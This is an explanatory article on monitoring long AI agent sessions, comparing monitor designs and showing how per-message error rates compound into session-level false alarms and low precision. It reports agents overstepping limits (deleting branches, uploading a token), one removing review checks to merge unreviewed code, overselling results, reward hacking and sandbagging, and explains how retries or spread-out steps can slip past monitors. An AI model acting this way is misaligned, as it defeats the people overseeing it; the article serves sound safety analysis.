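# Per-Message and Whole-Trajectory Monitoring of Long AI Agent Sessions, and the Error Rates of Each

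## What a monitor reads, scores and flags

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using software tools to run commands, edit files, read web pages and send email. Companies now let agents work for hours with little supervision, and some of their actions are harmful. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents within the company. Agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

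A monitor is a separate classifier, usually a second language model, that reads some part of the agent's record and scores how suspicious it is. If the score reaches a set threshold, the monitor raises a flag, which triggers a block or a human review. The monitor can score each message alone, re-read the growing record at each step, or score the whole record once at the end. This choice affects how often it raises false alarms and misses real harm, and matters more as sessions get longer.

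### An agent session

A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task. It starts with a user's request, and the model responds with a tool call, which is an instruction such as "run the test suite". The software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the session's record. The model then reads the updated record and makes its next call, and this repeats until it returns a final answer. Each request, agent reply, tool call and tool result counts as one message. A turn is one agent step together with what it responds to. The trajectory, or transcript, is the ordered record of all messages.

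Most sessions are short. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13.5 million sessions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from one week in June 2026. The median session had 15 model calls and 13 tool calls and lasted about four minutes. At the 90th percentile the figures were about 100 model calls, 111 tool calls and three hours. (Their paper uses "turn" more broadly, for a user's prompt and all the work that follows it.)

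Some sessions are much longer than that. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions of two other coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, from 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls, the mean was 101, and the 99th percentile was 1,438. Each call comes with a result, so a session at the 99th percentile holds nearly 2,900 messages, not counting requests and replies. The developers were researchers who build software systems and probably use agents more heavily than the average Copilot customer, but in both datasets a small share of sessions are far longer than the rest.

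Tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, are another measure of length. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, and research tasks can run much longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined an evaluation in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which are further agents that carry out delegated parts of the work. Some tests are long by design. Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, takes 2,000 turns, according to a slide from the testing company Andon Labs in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026). The other benchmarks on the slide take 175 or fewer.

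Compaction and delegation complicate what it means for a monitor to read a whole session. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the agent software compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Liu and colleagues found compaction in only 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all tokens. A monitor that reads the full log may therefore face more text than the agent ever had in front of it at once. Agents can also delegate work to sub-agents, which produced 89% of the tokens in the run that Pilditch and colleagues studied. A monitor attached only to the lead agent would have missed most of that text.

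### View, cadence, scoring function, threshold

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally describes a monitor in terms of four choices, a description that fits nearly every monitor in the literature.

The view is the part of the trajectory that the monitor reads to give a score. It can be one message or the entire record, and it can leave out certain kinds of message. Auto mode, the monitor that Anthropic built into Claude Code, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removed tool results because they can carry hostile instructions from outside. Putting both back made the monitor worse on their test set of overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked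 actions that users had plainly asked for.

Cadence is how often, and at which messages, the monitor gives a score. Auto mode skips file reads and edits inside the project folder and scores riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. Another monitor might score every message, every tenth message, or only the last.

The scoring function turns what the monitor reads into a number. Pramod and colleagues ask a language model for a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and for most of their models they average five answers. Other monitors return a probability, or a yes or no.

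Finally, the monitor flags whatever scores at or above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. When the monitor gives only a yes-or-no verdict, the wording of its prompt sets the threshold. For example, the first filter in auto mode is instructed to "err on the side of blocking".

The first flag is the earliest message whose score reaches the threshold. If $C$ is the set of messages at which the monitor gives a score, $\sigma_t$ the score at message $t$, and $\theta$ the threshold, then the first flag falls at

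$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{\,t \in C : \sigma_t \ge \theta\,\}$$

and if no score gets that high, there is no first flag. A consequence of this definition is easy to overlook. A session contains a flag exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold, so one stray high score anywhere is enough, and no number of calm scores afterwards takes it back. Test procedures often build this in. *AgentForesight* (2026), which audits groups of cooperating agents, stops reading at the first alarm, and *StepShield* (2026) records only the first step that a detector flags.

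### One session under each design

In this example, a coding agent moves a company's billing system to a new database in a session of 1,000 messages, which average 500 tokens each and total 500,000. That is long but not unusual, since the lead agent in the research evaluation above made 554 tool calls, which together with their results come to about as many messages. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that a monitor that scores repeatedly does so after every message. Scoring once a turn would roughly halve the number of scores.

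| Design | Read for each score | Scores | Messages read in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-message | the current message | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed-window, sliding | the latest 8 messages | 1,000 | 7,972 |
| Fixed-window, in blocks | a block of 8 messages | 125 | 1,000 |
| Growing-prefix | everything so far | 1,000 | 500,500 |
| Whole-trajectory | the complete session | 1 | 1,000 |

Per-message monitoring is the simplest. Message 700 gets the score it would have got as the only message in the world.

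A monitor can get a little more context by reading a fixed window of messages, either as a sliding window or in separate blocks. A sliding window of eight messages moves forward one message at a time, so the monitor reads most messages eight times. Blocks do not overlap, so the monitor reads each message once. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studies blocks of one to eight planned actions, which its monitors review in a single call before any of the actions run.

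In growing-prefix monitoring, the monitor bases its first score on one message and its last on all 1,000. It reads about 250 million tokens in total for a session of half a million. According to Zhu and colleagues, model providers store text that a model has already processed and charge roughly a tenth of the normal price to read it again. Even at that price, monitoring would cost about fifty times as much as reading the session once.

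Whole-trajectory monitoring means giving one verdict on the complete session. People also use the phrase for growing-prefix monitoring, which gives a new verdict at every message on the transcript so far, because both are described as reading "the full transcript". A single verdict at the end has only one chance to raise a false alarm and can take into account how everything turned out, but it arrives after any damage. Growing-prefix monitoring can stop an action in time, but in a 1,000-message session it has 1,000 chances to be wrong. Auto mode is a growing-prefix monitor with a filtered view, since its classifier reads the user messages and tool calls accumulated so far, although from outside it looks like a check on individual actions.

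### Counting errors

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are harmful. The base rate, the share of cases that are in fact harmful, is 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All sessions | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The catch rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. Precision can be low even when the other two rates look respectable, because it also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases that are harmful. If 2 of the thousand sessions were harmful instead of 20, and the catch and false-positive rates stayed the same, precision would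 drop to about 3%.

Informedness is the catch rate minus the false-positive rate, in this case 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A value of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Han and colleagues use it as their main score because the catch rate alone is easy to inflate. For example, a monitor that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but an informedness of 0. Informedness does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing designs, but it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few operators would agree with.

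These numbers all depend on the chosen threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful sessions score 9 and 6 and three harmless ones score 7, 3 and 2, the harmful session scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. A high AUC means that the scores mostly rank harmful cases above harmless ones, but an operator can't use AUC alone to choose a threshold or to determine whether the number of alarms at that threshold would be manageable.

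### Per message or per session

These rates mean little unless the unit is stated. Suppose a monitor scores every message in 100 harmless sessions of 1,000 messages each and raises 100 false flags. Its false-positive rate per message is 0.1%, however the flags are distributed. Its rate per session is 1% if all the flags fall in one unusual session, but 100% if one falls in each session, in which case every user is interrupted.

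Published figures for auto mode show the gap between per-call and per-session rates. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% per harmless call on a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included at least one denial. These figures come from different users and periods, and the 10% includes correct denials, so nobody can derive one from the other. Still, a reader who mistook 0.4% for the share of interrupted sessions would expect one in 250 rather than the roughly one in ten at Gusto.

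The consequences of a flag also matter. Auto mode returns a denial to the agent, which usually finds another route, and the software brings in a human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. A false flag there results in one retry. In a system that ends the session at the first flag, the same error would throw away hours of work.

Catch rates also depend on whether they are counted per message or per session. If a harmful session contains five harmful messages and the monitor flags one of them, it has caught 20% of the messages and 100% of the sessions. A flag on an innocent message in a harmful session also usually counts as a catch at session level, even though the monitor missed the actual harm. *AgentForesight* guards against this by also counting how often the auditor identifies the exact step at which the run went wrong. *StepShield* counts false alarms per clean trajectory,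 the natural unit for an operator who wants to know how many sessions the monitor will disturb.

### The two questions

Reading accumulated context may raise or lower the rate of false alarms. By message 900 of the billing migration, the agent has hit login errors, deleted old tables and switched off a failing test, all for good reasons. A per-message monitor scores message 900 without this history, while a growing-prefix monitor reads all of it. The accumulated small oddities may raise the growing-prefix monitor's score for an ordinary command, and *Paranoid Monitors* reports an effect of this kind. Context could just as well lower the score, since it also contains the user's permission to delete the tables.

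Scoring messages one at a time can miss a distributed attack, in which an agent pursues a harmful aim through messages that each look harmless alone. Suppose that at message 140 an agent writes a script to export customer records, a normal step in a migration. At message 460 it creates a publicly readable storage folder for the new website's images. At message 930 it changes the script's output address to that folder, whose name doesn't indicate that it is public, and runs the script. A monitor would need to read all three messages together to see that the agent has published the customers' records.

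## How small per-message error rates add up over a session

An error rate that looks excellent per message can be unusable per session once a monitor has given a thousand scores, even if longer context makes the monitor no more or less likely to flag a message.

### The chance of at least one false flag

Let $p$ be the probability that a monitor flags a harmless message, so that it passes the message with probability $1-p$. Suppose for now that the scores are independent, meaning that the result at one message carries no information about the result at any other. The monitor then passes all $n$ messages of a harmless session with probability $(1-p)^n$, and it raises at least one false flag with probability

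$$F = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message, the probability that it raises no false flags in the 1,000-message billing migration is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore 63%, and it rises to 95% at 3,000 messages.

| False-positive rate per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages | 3,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
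| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because $F$ depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of false flags in the session. For small $p$, the formula is very close to $1-e^{-np}$. When $np$ is far below 1, the session rate is roughly $np$. At $np = 1$, as in the billing migration, 37% of harmless sessions have no false flag, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more.

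The median Copilot session that Liu and colleagues analysed had 13 tool calls. A monitor that scores each call at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 1.3% of harmless sessions of that length. It would flag 10.5% at their 90th percentile, 111 calls, and 76% at the 99th percentile of the heavier users in *TraceLab*, 1,438 calls. A developer who tests a monitor on typical sessions will therefore see almost none of these false flags, which affect users in long sessions with hours of work at stake.

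An operator can also run the formula backwards. To hold the session rate at some target $\alpha$, the monitor needs

$$p = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n} \approx \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

Statisticians call the exact expression the Šidák correction and the approximation the Bonferroni correction. $p$ has to be about 1 in 100,000 for a 1% chance of a false flag over 1,000 messages.

Even checking that a monitor is that good is hard. If a monitor flags none of $N$ independent harmless messages, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about $3/N$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless messages with no flags. If a monitor raised no flags on 10,000 harmless calls, the size of the sample Anthropic used for auto mode, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would produce at least one false flag in 26% of 1,000-message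 sessions.

A stricter threshold also misses more harmful messages. How many more depends on how far the scores of harmful messages lie above those of harmless ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful messages when $p$ is 0.1%. Raising the threshold until $p$ is 1 in 100,000 then lowers the catch rate to 54%. Real scores rarely follow bell curves, especially in the far tails where these thresholds sit, so the exact figure means little, but raising the threshold can never increase the catch rate.

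### Correlated scores

The assumption that errors are independent across messages fits agent sessions poorly, because some sessions are unusual from start to finish. An agent that a security team uses to test its own network will run commands that look like attacks all day, while an agent that fixes spelling in a manual will rarely do anything a monitor would flag. False flags therefore tend to cluster in the same few sessions.

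Suppose that 10% of harmless sessions look odd and have a false-positive rate of 1% per message, while the other 90% have a rate of zero. The average per message is still 0.1%. But over 1,000 messages the monitor flags nearly all of the odd sessions and none of the others, so about 10% of sessions contain a false flag instead of 63%. Any such variation between sessions lowers the session-level rate below the independent figure, because $F$ flattens out as $p$ rises. Once a session is almost sure to contain a flag, further flags in it don't add to the number of flagged sessions.

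The size of the effect depends on how much of the variance in scores is shared across a session. Suppose each score is the sum of two normally distributed parts, one fixed for the whole session and one drawn anew for each message, and keep $p$ at 0.1%. If the session part accounts for half of the variance, the chance of a false flag over 1,000 messages is about 14%. If it accounts for 90%, the chance is about 1.5%. Both cases average one false flag per session, so a flagged session contains about seven in the first case and more than sixty in the second. If a company sends every flag to a reviewer, correlation doesn't reduce the reviewer's work unless the company groups the flags by session first. If the company instead halts a session at the first flag, correlation greatly reduces the number of sessions halted, although the same users face repeated halts.

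Without assumptions about how the scores within a session are related, we know only that $F$ lies between $p$ and $np$. It equals $p$ when the monitor flags either every message of a session or none. It equals $np$ (as long as that is at most 1) when no session contains more than one false flag, which is slightly higher than the rate under independence. It would be strange in practice for one false flag to make others in the same session less likely, so the rate under independence is a sensible upper estimate.

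Growing-prefix monitoring has a stronger source of correlation. At message 701, the monitor rereads the previous 700 messages plus one new one. If it did not flag the session at message 700, it usually won't at message 701. If new messages never change the verdict, 1,000 readings amount to a single check and $F$ equals $p$. If the newest message alone determines each score, the readings are effectively independent. Real monitors should fall somewhere between these extremes. For example, if it takes 50 messages for the score to become effectively independent of its earlier value, the session contains about 20 independent checks, and at 0.1% each the chance of a false flag is about 2%.

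Language models often give slightly different answers to the same text, and this random variation is independent from one reading to the next. If the agent deletes some old tables at message 140, the deletion might look just suspicious enough that each reading that includes it has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold through random variation. A per-message monitor reads the deletion once, so the risk of a flag is 1%. A growing-prefix monitor rereads it at each of the 860 messages that follow, with the same risk each time, and will almost certainly raise a flag before the session ends. Averaging several answers per score, as Pramod and colleagues do, reduces the variation but requires several times as many model calls. The calculation also assumes that $p$, the chance of a flag at each reading, stays constant as the transcript grows, which needs to be tested.

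### A probe that scores every call

There is at least one experiment in which a researcher measured the per-call and the per-session rate on the same sessions. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, put two agents in a simulated workspace. The first holds a secret, such as a login token for deploying software, and its operator has forbidden it to share that secret. The second keeps asking for it, for up to 20 rounds. Sometimes the first agent refuses throughout, and sometimes it refuses for a while and then gives in. The monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on the language model's internal activations, and it scores each model call before the model has written anything. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, in which the second agent never asks for the secret. (An episode is a session in this setting.)

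The test set for one model, Qwen3-32B, had 89 episodes in which the second agent pressed for the secret. The first agent leaked it in 38 and refused to the end in the other 51. The probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls, or 82%, and flagged 5.5% of the calls in the refusing episodes. This is a good detector by the standards of the field. At a similar flag rate, a commercial text monitor that wasn't trained on the task caught 26% of the leaks.

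The result is much worse per episode. The median refusing episode had 23 scored calls. If each call independently had a 5% chance of being flagged, 69% of episodes that long would contain at least one flag, but only 59% of refusing episodes did. Raghav attributes the difference to flags clustering in the same episodes. At the actual flag rate of 5.5% per call, the expected share would be 73% if calls were independent, and the observed 59% is what about 16 independent calls would produce. With only 51 refusing episodes, the 59% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much clustering lowers the share of flagged episodes. Even so, halting at the first flag would very likely have stopped around half or more of the agents that were doing as they were told.

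Raghav then looked at a threshold strict enough that only about one in twenty refusing episodes contained a flag. At 23 calls per episode, the formula that assumes independent flags gives a per-call rate of about 0.2%, and the threshold flagged 0.1% of the calls in refusing episodes. The share of leaking calls caught fell from 82% to 21%. The probe flagged 10 of the 38 leaking episodes (26%) at or before the first leak. This is slightly higher than the 21% of leaking calls because a flag on an earlier call in the episode also counts.

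Even these numbers somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because Raghav picked the strict threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold picked on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of refusing test episodes, about six times the intended rate. Requiring a second detector to agree before halting did not help either. The best pair caught 9 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10, because the second detector missed most leaks at strict settings.

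The episodes are also short. By the formula, a 1,000-call episode would need a per-call rate more than forty times lower than a 23-call one. Raghav scored only the calls after the agent had first read the secret, so a deployed probe that scored every call would have more chances to raise false flags. On the other hand, the six scenarios all come from one template, and a probe trained on more varied data might distinguish leaks more accurately.

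Some statistical tests instead keep the error rate for the whole session at a set level, however often the monitor checks. They control false alarms more efficiently than simply dividing by $n$, but they too make the monitor catch fewer problems or catch them later.

### Several chances to catch harm

Repetition also works in the monitor's favour. If a harmful session contains $k$ harmful messages and the monitor catches each with probability $c$, independently, it catches the session with probability

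$$C = 1-(1-c)^k$$

Coding agents sometimes misbehave in several visible steps. The research lab Transluce published one such case in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). A software project required an approving review and a passing automatic check before anyone could merge code into its main branch. The agent told the user that it was merging, removed both requirements, merged its unreviewed code and put the requirements back. The merged code went straight to a live system. A monitor that reads single messages would have had three chances to flag the misbehavior, at the removal, the merge and the restoration.

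If a monitor catches 50% of harmful messages, it has an 87.5% chance of catching at least one of three and a 97% chance of catching at least one of five. These extra chances can make up for much of the detection lost to a strict threshold. In the bell-curve illustration above, the strict threshold cut the catch rate per message from 90% to 54%, but the monitor still catches 90% of sessions that contain three harmful messages.

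The formula usually overstates the benefit, because misses are correlated as well. A monitor that does not classify removing a review requirement as harmful will probably not flag it when the agent does it again. A long session may also contain a thousand harmless messages and only a handful of harmful ones, so there are far more chances for false alarms than for catches. If an agent can do its damage in one message, such as a single command that sends a password elsewhere, the monitor has only one chance to catch it.

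A flag can also come too late. The chance of flagging the *first* harmful message remains $c$, however many follow. In the Transluce case, a flag on the last step would have come after the unreviewed code was already running.

If a flag blocks one action but lets the session continue, as in auto mode, repeated attempts can help the agent get a harmful action through. Suppose the monitor blocks each harmful attempt with probability 80%, independently. An agent that tries five times gets at least one attempt through with probability $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. Auto mode brings in a human after three denials in a row, which would lower the figure to $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. The formula for $C$ is right only when a catch ends the session or alerts somebody who will end it.

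### Bayes' rule and the rarity of harm

So far the calculation has treated harmless and harmful sessions separately. An operator sees only flags, and wants to know how many of them are real. That is precision, and Bayes' rule gives it. With catch rate $c$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,b}{c\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, whether harmful or not.

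Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 0.9% of its flags (90 out of 10,089) are correct. If the false-positive rate per session is 0.01% instead, the monitor flags about 100 harmless sessions, and about 47% of its flags are correct.

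When harm is rare, precision depends far more on $f$ than on the catch rate. In the first case, a perfect catch rate would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

Axelsson (2000) gives a medical example in which a patient tests positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, on a test that is 99% accurate. The patient's chance of having the disease is still only about 1%, because healthy people are so numerous that the false positives among them outnumber the sick. People tend to find this surprising. Psychologists call the habit of ignoring how rare the disease is the base-rate fallacy.

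Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argues that the usefulness of an intrusion detector, which automatically searches computer activity logs for attacks, is limited by its false-alarm rate and not by its ability to recognise attacks. Suppose a network produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 belong to an attack. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 entry in 1,000 raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so 2% of its alarms are real. For two in three alarms to be real, it must wrongly flag no more than about 1 entry in 100,000. In the 1999 version of the paper, Axelsson put the required rate at that order of magnitude and called it perhaps unattainable.

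Axelsson's figure of 1 in 100,000 happens to match the per-message rate given above for keeping the false-positive rate of a 1,000-message session at 1%. The first comes from the rarity of attacks, and the second from the number of checks in a session. A monitor of long agent sessions has to deal with both rare attacks and many checks. To reach the 47% precision in the example, its false-positive rate per session has to be 0.01%, which over 1,000 independent scores means wrongly flagging only 1 message in 10 million.

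Axelsson's argument makes two assumptions that may not hold for AI agents. The first is that a person must spend time on each false alarm. When the response is automatic and causes little disruption, as with auto mode's denials, a precision of a few percent may be tolerable. The second is that harm is rare, which is not true of some kinds of misbehaviour.

### Precision per message and per session

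Applying Bayes' rule to messages instead of sessions changes the answer, even for the same monitor on the same data. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is still harmful, every session has 1,000 messages, and the harmful session contains five harmful messages. Then five of the 10 million messages in 10,000 sessions are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 2 million per message.

If the 90% catch rate and 1% false-positive rate from the session example applied to each message instead, the monitor would raise an average of 4.5 true flags and 100,000 false ones. Nearly every session would contain at least one false flag.

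To match the original session-level figures, the monitor needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per message, which gives 1% per session. It needs a catch rate of only 37% per message, since five independent chances at 37% give a 90% chance of at least one catch. At these rates, it raises about 1.8 true flags and 100 false ones. The last row of the table shows the same monitor with its false flags arriving in clusters of five.

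| Monitor | False flags in 10 million messages | Precision per message | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives and 90% caught per message | 100,000 | 0.005% | practically all | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 and 37%, false flags scattered | 100 | 1.8% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 and 37%, false flags in fives | 100 | 1.8% | 20 | 4.3% |

Precision per message is twice as high as per session in the second row and less than half as high in the third. The difference comes from how many flags each flagged session contains. In terms of odds (real flags divided by false ones),

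$$\text{odds per message} = \text{odds per session} \times \frac{\text{true flags per flagged harmful session}}{\text{false flags per flagged harmless session}}$$

The per-message figure is higher than the per-session figure if harmful sessions set off more flags each than harmless ones do. It is lower if a few unusual but harmless sessions produce long runs of false flags.

Raghav's probe shows such a gap in real data. Leaking calls made up about 2% of the scored calls in the test episodes, and 24% of the calls that the probe flagged were real leaks. The probe flagged about 30 refusing episodes and between 31 and 38 leaking ones, so its precision per episode was between 51% and 56%. Precision is higher per episode partly because a false flag early in an episode that later leaks counts as correct. The main reason, though, is the design of the experiment, in which 43% of episodes leaked, a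 rate that operators should not expect outside a laboratory.

### Measured base rates and alarm loads

Measuring a base rate requires deciding which sessions were harmful, and for thousands of long transcripts the judge is usually another language model. In the Transluce study, one of the better attempts, Zhang et al. (2026) examined about 8,600 real sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own use of coding agents. They looked for two behaviours. Monitor evasion means weakening a check or review without the user's permission, as in the branch case above. Overselling means giving the user an overly favourable impression of the work, for instance by reporting that tests pass when nobody ran them.

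| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or its consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching a live system. The language model Claude Opus 5 judged the cases using a long written rubric. To check its verdicts, the researchers ran it on 100 random sessions, read the ones it marked severe, and revised the rubric where they disagreed. They also compared its verdicts with a small set they labelled by hand. Later they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue the agent's side in every severe case and decide whether the verdict should stand, and used the disagreements to revise the rubric again.

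The 1.9% figure is the rate at which a carefully tuned judge raised flags, and the true base rate could differ. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless sessions as severe, about half of the roughly 95 cases of monitor evasion in SWE-chat would be mistakes. Transluce's own sessions are some evidence against an error rate that high. The same judge found at most one severe case of monitor evasion among 3,671 of them, where a 1% false-positive rate would have produced about 37. Its false-positive rate on those sessions is probably below about 0.13%, though SWE-chat covers other people's projects and may contain more that looks suspicious. The checks on the judge were mainly meant to avoid false alarms, so it may also have missed cases.

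The gap between the two collections' base rates is large enough to change the same monitor's precision substantially. The monitor in the Bayes example has a 90% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate per session. At a base rate of 1.9%, about 64% of its flags are real. At 0.1%, the rate of overselling in Transluce's own sessions, only 8% are. Operators can therefore learn very little about precision in their own deployment from a figure measured in someone else's.

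Base rates also depend on the agent. The safety company Gray Swan tests models in 25 scenarios for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of completing the task as intended. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates come from test scenarios, so they cannot stand in for rates in ordinary use. At these rates, with the same monitor, 99% of flags on Gemini 3.8 Flash would be real, compared with 42% on GPT-6.2 Astra. As agents cheat less, a larger share of the flags is false, and reviewers may be tempted to stop reading them.

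Session length probably affects the base rate of misconduct too. An agent that runs for 1,000 messages has more opportunities to cut corners than one that runs for ten, and the Transluce rubric scores a session by its worst point, so a later repair does not undo an offence. If harm and false flags both accumulate message by message, per-session precision may fall less with length than the compounding formula alone implies. There is no reason to expect this offset for an agent that plans its misconduct in advance.

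With a weak monitor, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) includes an experiment with 288 submissions from a small coding agent, of which only 4 contained an attempt to cheat the scoring. The monitor, a language model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 77 of 162 honest failures and 39 of 113 honest successes. Even if it also caught all four cheating attempts, only about 3% of those flags would have been correct. A second variant of the monitor lowered the false flags to 48 and 29, but even if it caught all four attempts, fewer than 5% of its flags would have been correct. Both variants flagged honest failures at a somewhat higher rate than honest successes.

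Much stronger models do better but still raise many false alarms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models. The best monitors that METR (2025) tested caught 80% to 90% of misbehaviour at a false-positive rate of 5% per transcript, with access to the agents' reasoning where it existed. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the tests with newer models as auditors. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Most of the sandbagging cases were created by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning, so the 80% figure may not apply to natural cases.

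OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a catch rate of about 98% for reward hacking, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is a precision of 40%. A monitor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false positive rate reaches 40% precision only if about 3.3% of sessions are bad. If 1 session in 10,000 is bad, the same monitor raises about 510 false alarms for each real catch.

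The work an alarm creates depends on how long it takes to read the session behind it. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on language models to analyse the transcripts and other evidence. Routine review would cost far less per session, but the number of alarms could be large. Liu and colleagues analysed a week of 13.5 million Copilot sessions. A false-positive rate of 1% per session would produce 135,000 false alarms in that week, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 500 people working full time.

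Labelling errors may also affect the 5% figure. METR expects about 6% of the MALT transcripts it presumed harmless to be mislabelled. If those transcripts contain unnoticed misbehaviour, some of the alarms counted as false are correct. Labels with a 6% error rate are too inaccurate to show that a monitor's false-positive rate is 0.01%. As a monitor improves, the labels become the larger source of error long before its false-positive rate is low enough for monitoring rare harm.

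Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are not up to catching nearly every bad case, but are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The reason is that an estimate can correct for known errors, while a verdict on a single session cannot. If a monitor flags a share $q$ of all sessions, the base rate is

$$b = \frac{q-f}{c-f}$$

If a monitor catches 98% of bad sessions, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 8.1% of all sessions, the operator can estimate a base rate of about 3.3% without knowing which flagged sessions are bad. This correction works only while the base rate $b$ is large compared with the uncertainty in the false-positive rate $f$. If 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, an error of 0.1 percentage points in $f$ shifts the estimate by about ten times the true base rate.

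## Whether longer input makes a monitor flag harmless work

The arithmetic so far used the same false-positive rate for every check. But a growing-prefix monitor reads more of the session at each check, which may change its false-positive rate. Late in the billing migration, for example, the accumulated oddities might lead it to flag an ordinary command that it would have passed at message 10.

### More checks, drift and ranking loss

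A longer session can cause more false alarms in three ways. First, the monitor checks more often, which raises the chance of at least one false flag even if longer input has no effect on its scores. Second, longer input can make scores drift upward for harmless and harmful work alike, so that more of both cross a fixed threshold. Third, longer input can make the monitor worse at ranking harmful work above harmless work.

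Suppose a monitor flags work that scores above a threshold of 2. On short input, scores for harmless work follow a bell curve centred on 0 and scores for harmful work follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens if long input moves both curves up by 1, or only the harmless one.

| | False-positive rate | Catch rate | AUC | Catch rate with the threshold reset to 2.3% false positives |
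|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short input | 2.3% | 84% | 0.98 | 84% |
| Long input, drift | 16% | 98% | 0.98 | 84% |
| Long input, ranking loss | 16% | 84% | 0.92 | 50% |

The false-positive rate is 16% under both drift and ranking loss, so an operator can't tell them apart from that rate alone. Setting a higher threshold for longer input corrects drift. It doesn't fix ranking loss, because the threshold that brings the false-positive rate back to 2.3% also cuts the catch rate to 50%. Drift can also raise the catch rate, so someone who measures only that rate may mistake drift for an improvement.

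Either one makes false flags accumulate faster over a session. If the false-positive rate per message rises steadily from 0.1% at the first message to 0.3% at the thousandth, the chance of at least one false flag is 86%, compared with 63% if the rate stays at 0.1%.

### Plans that differ in one action

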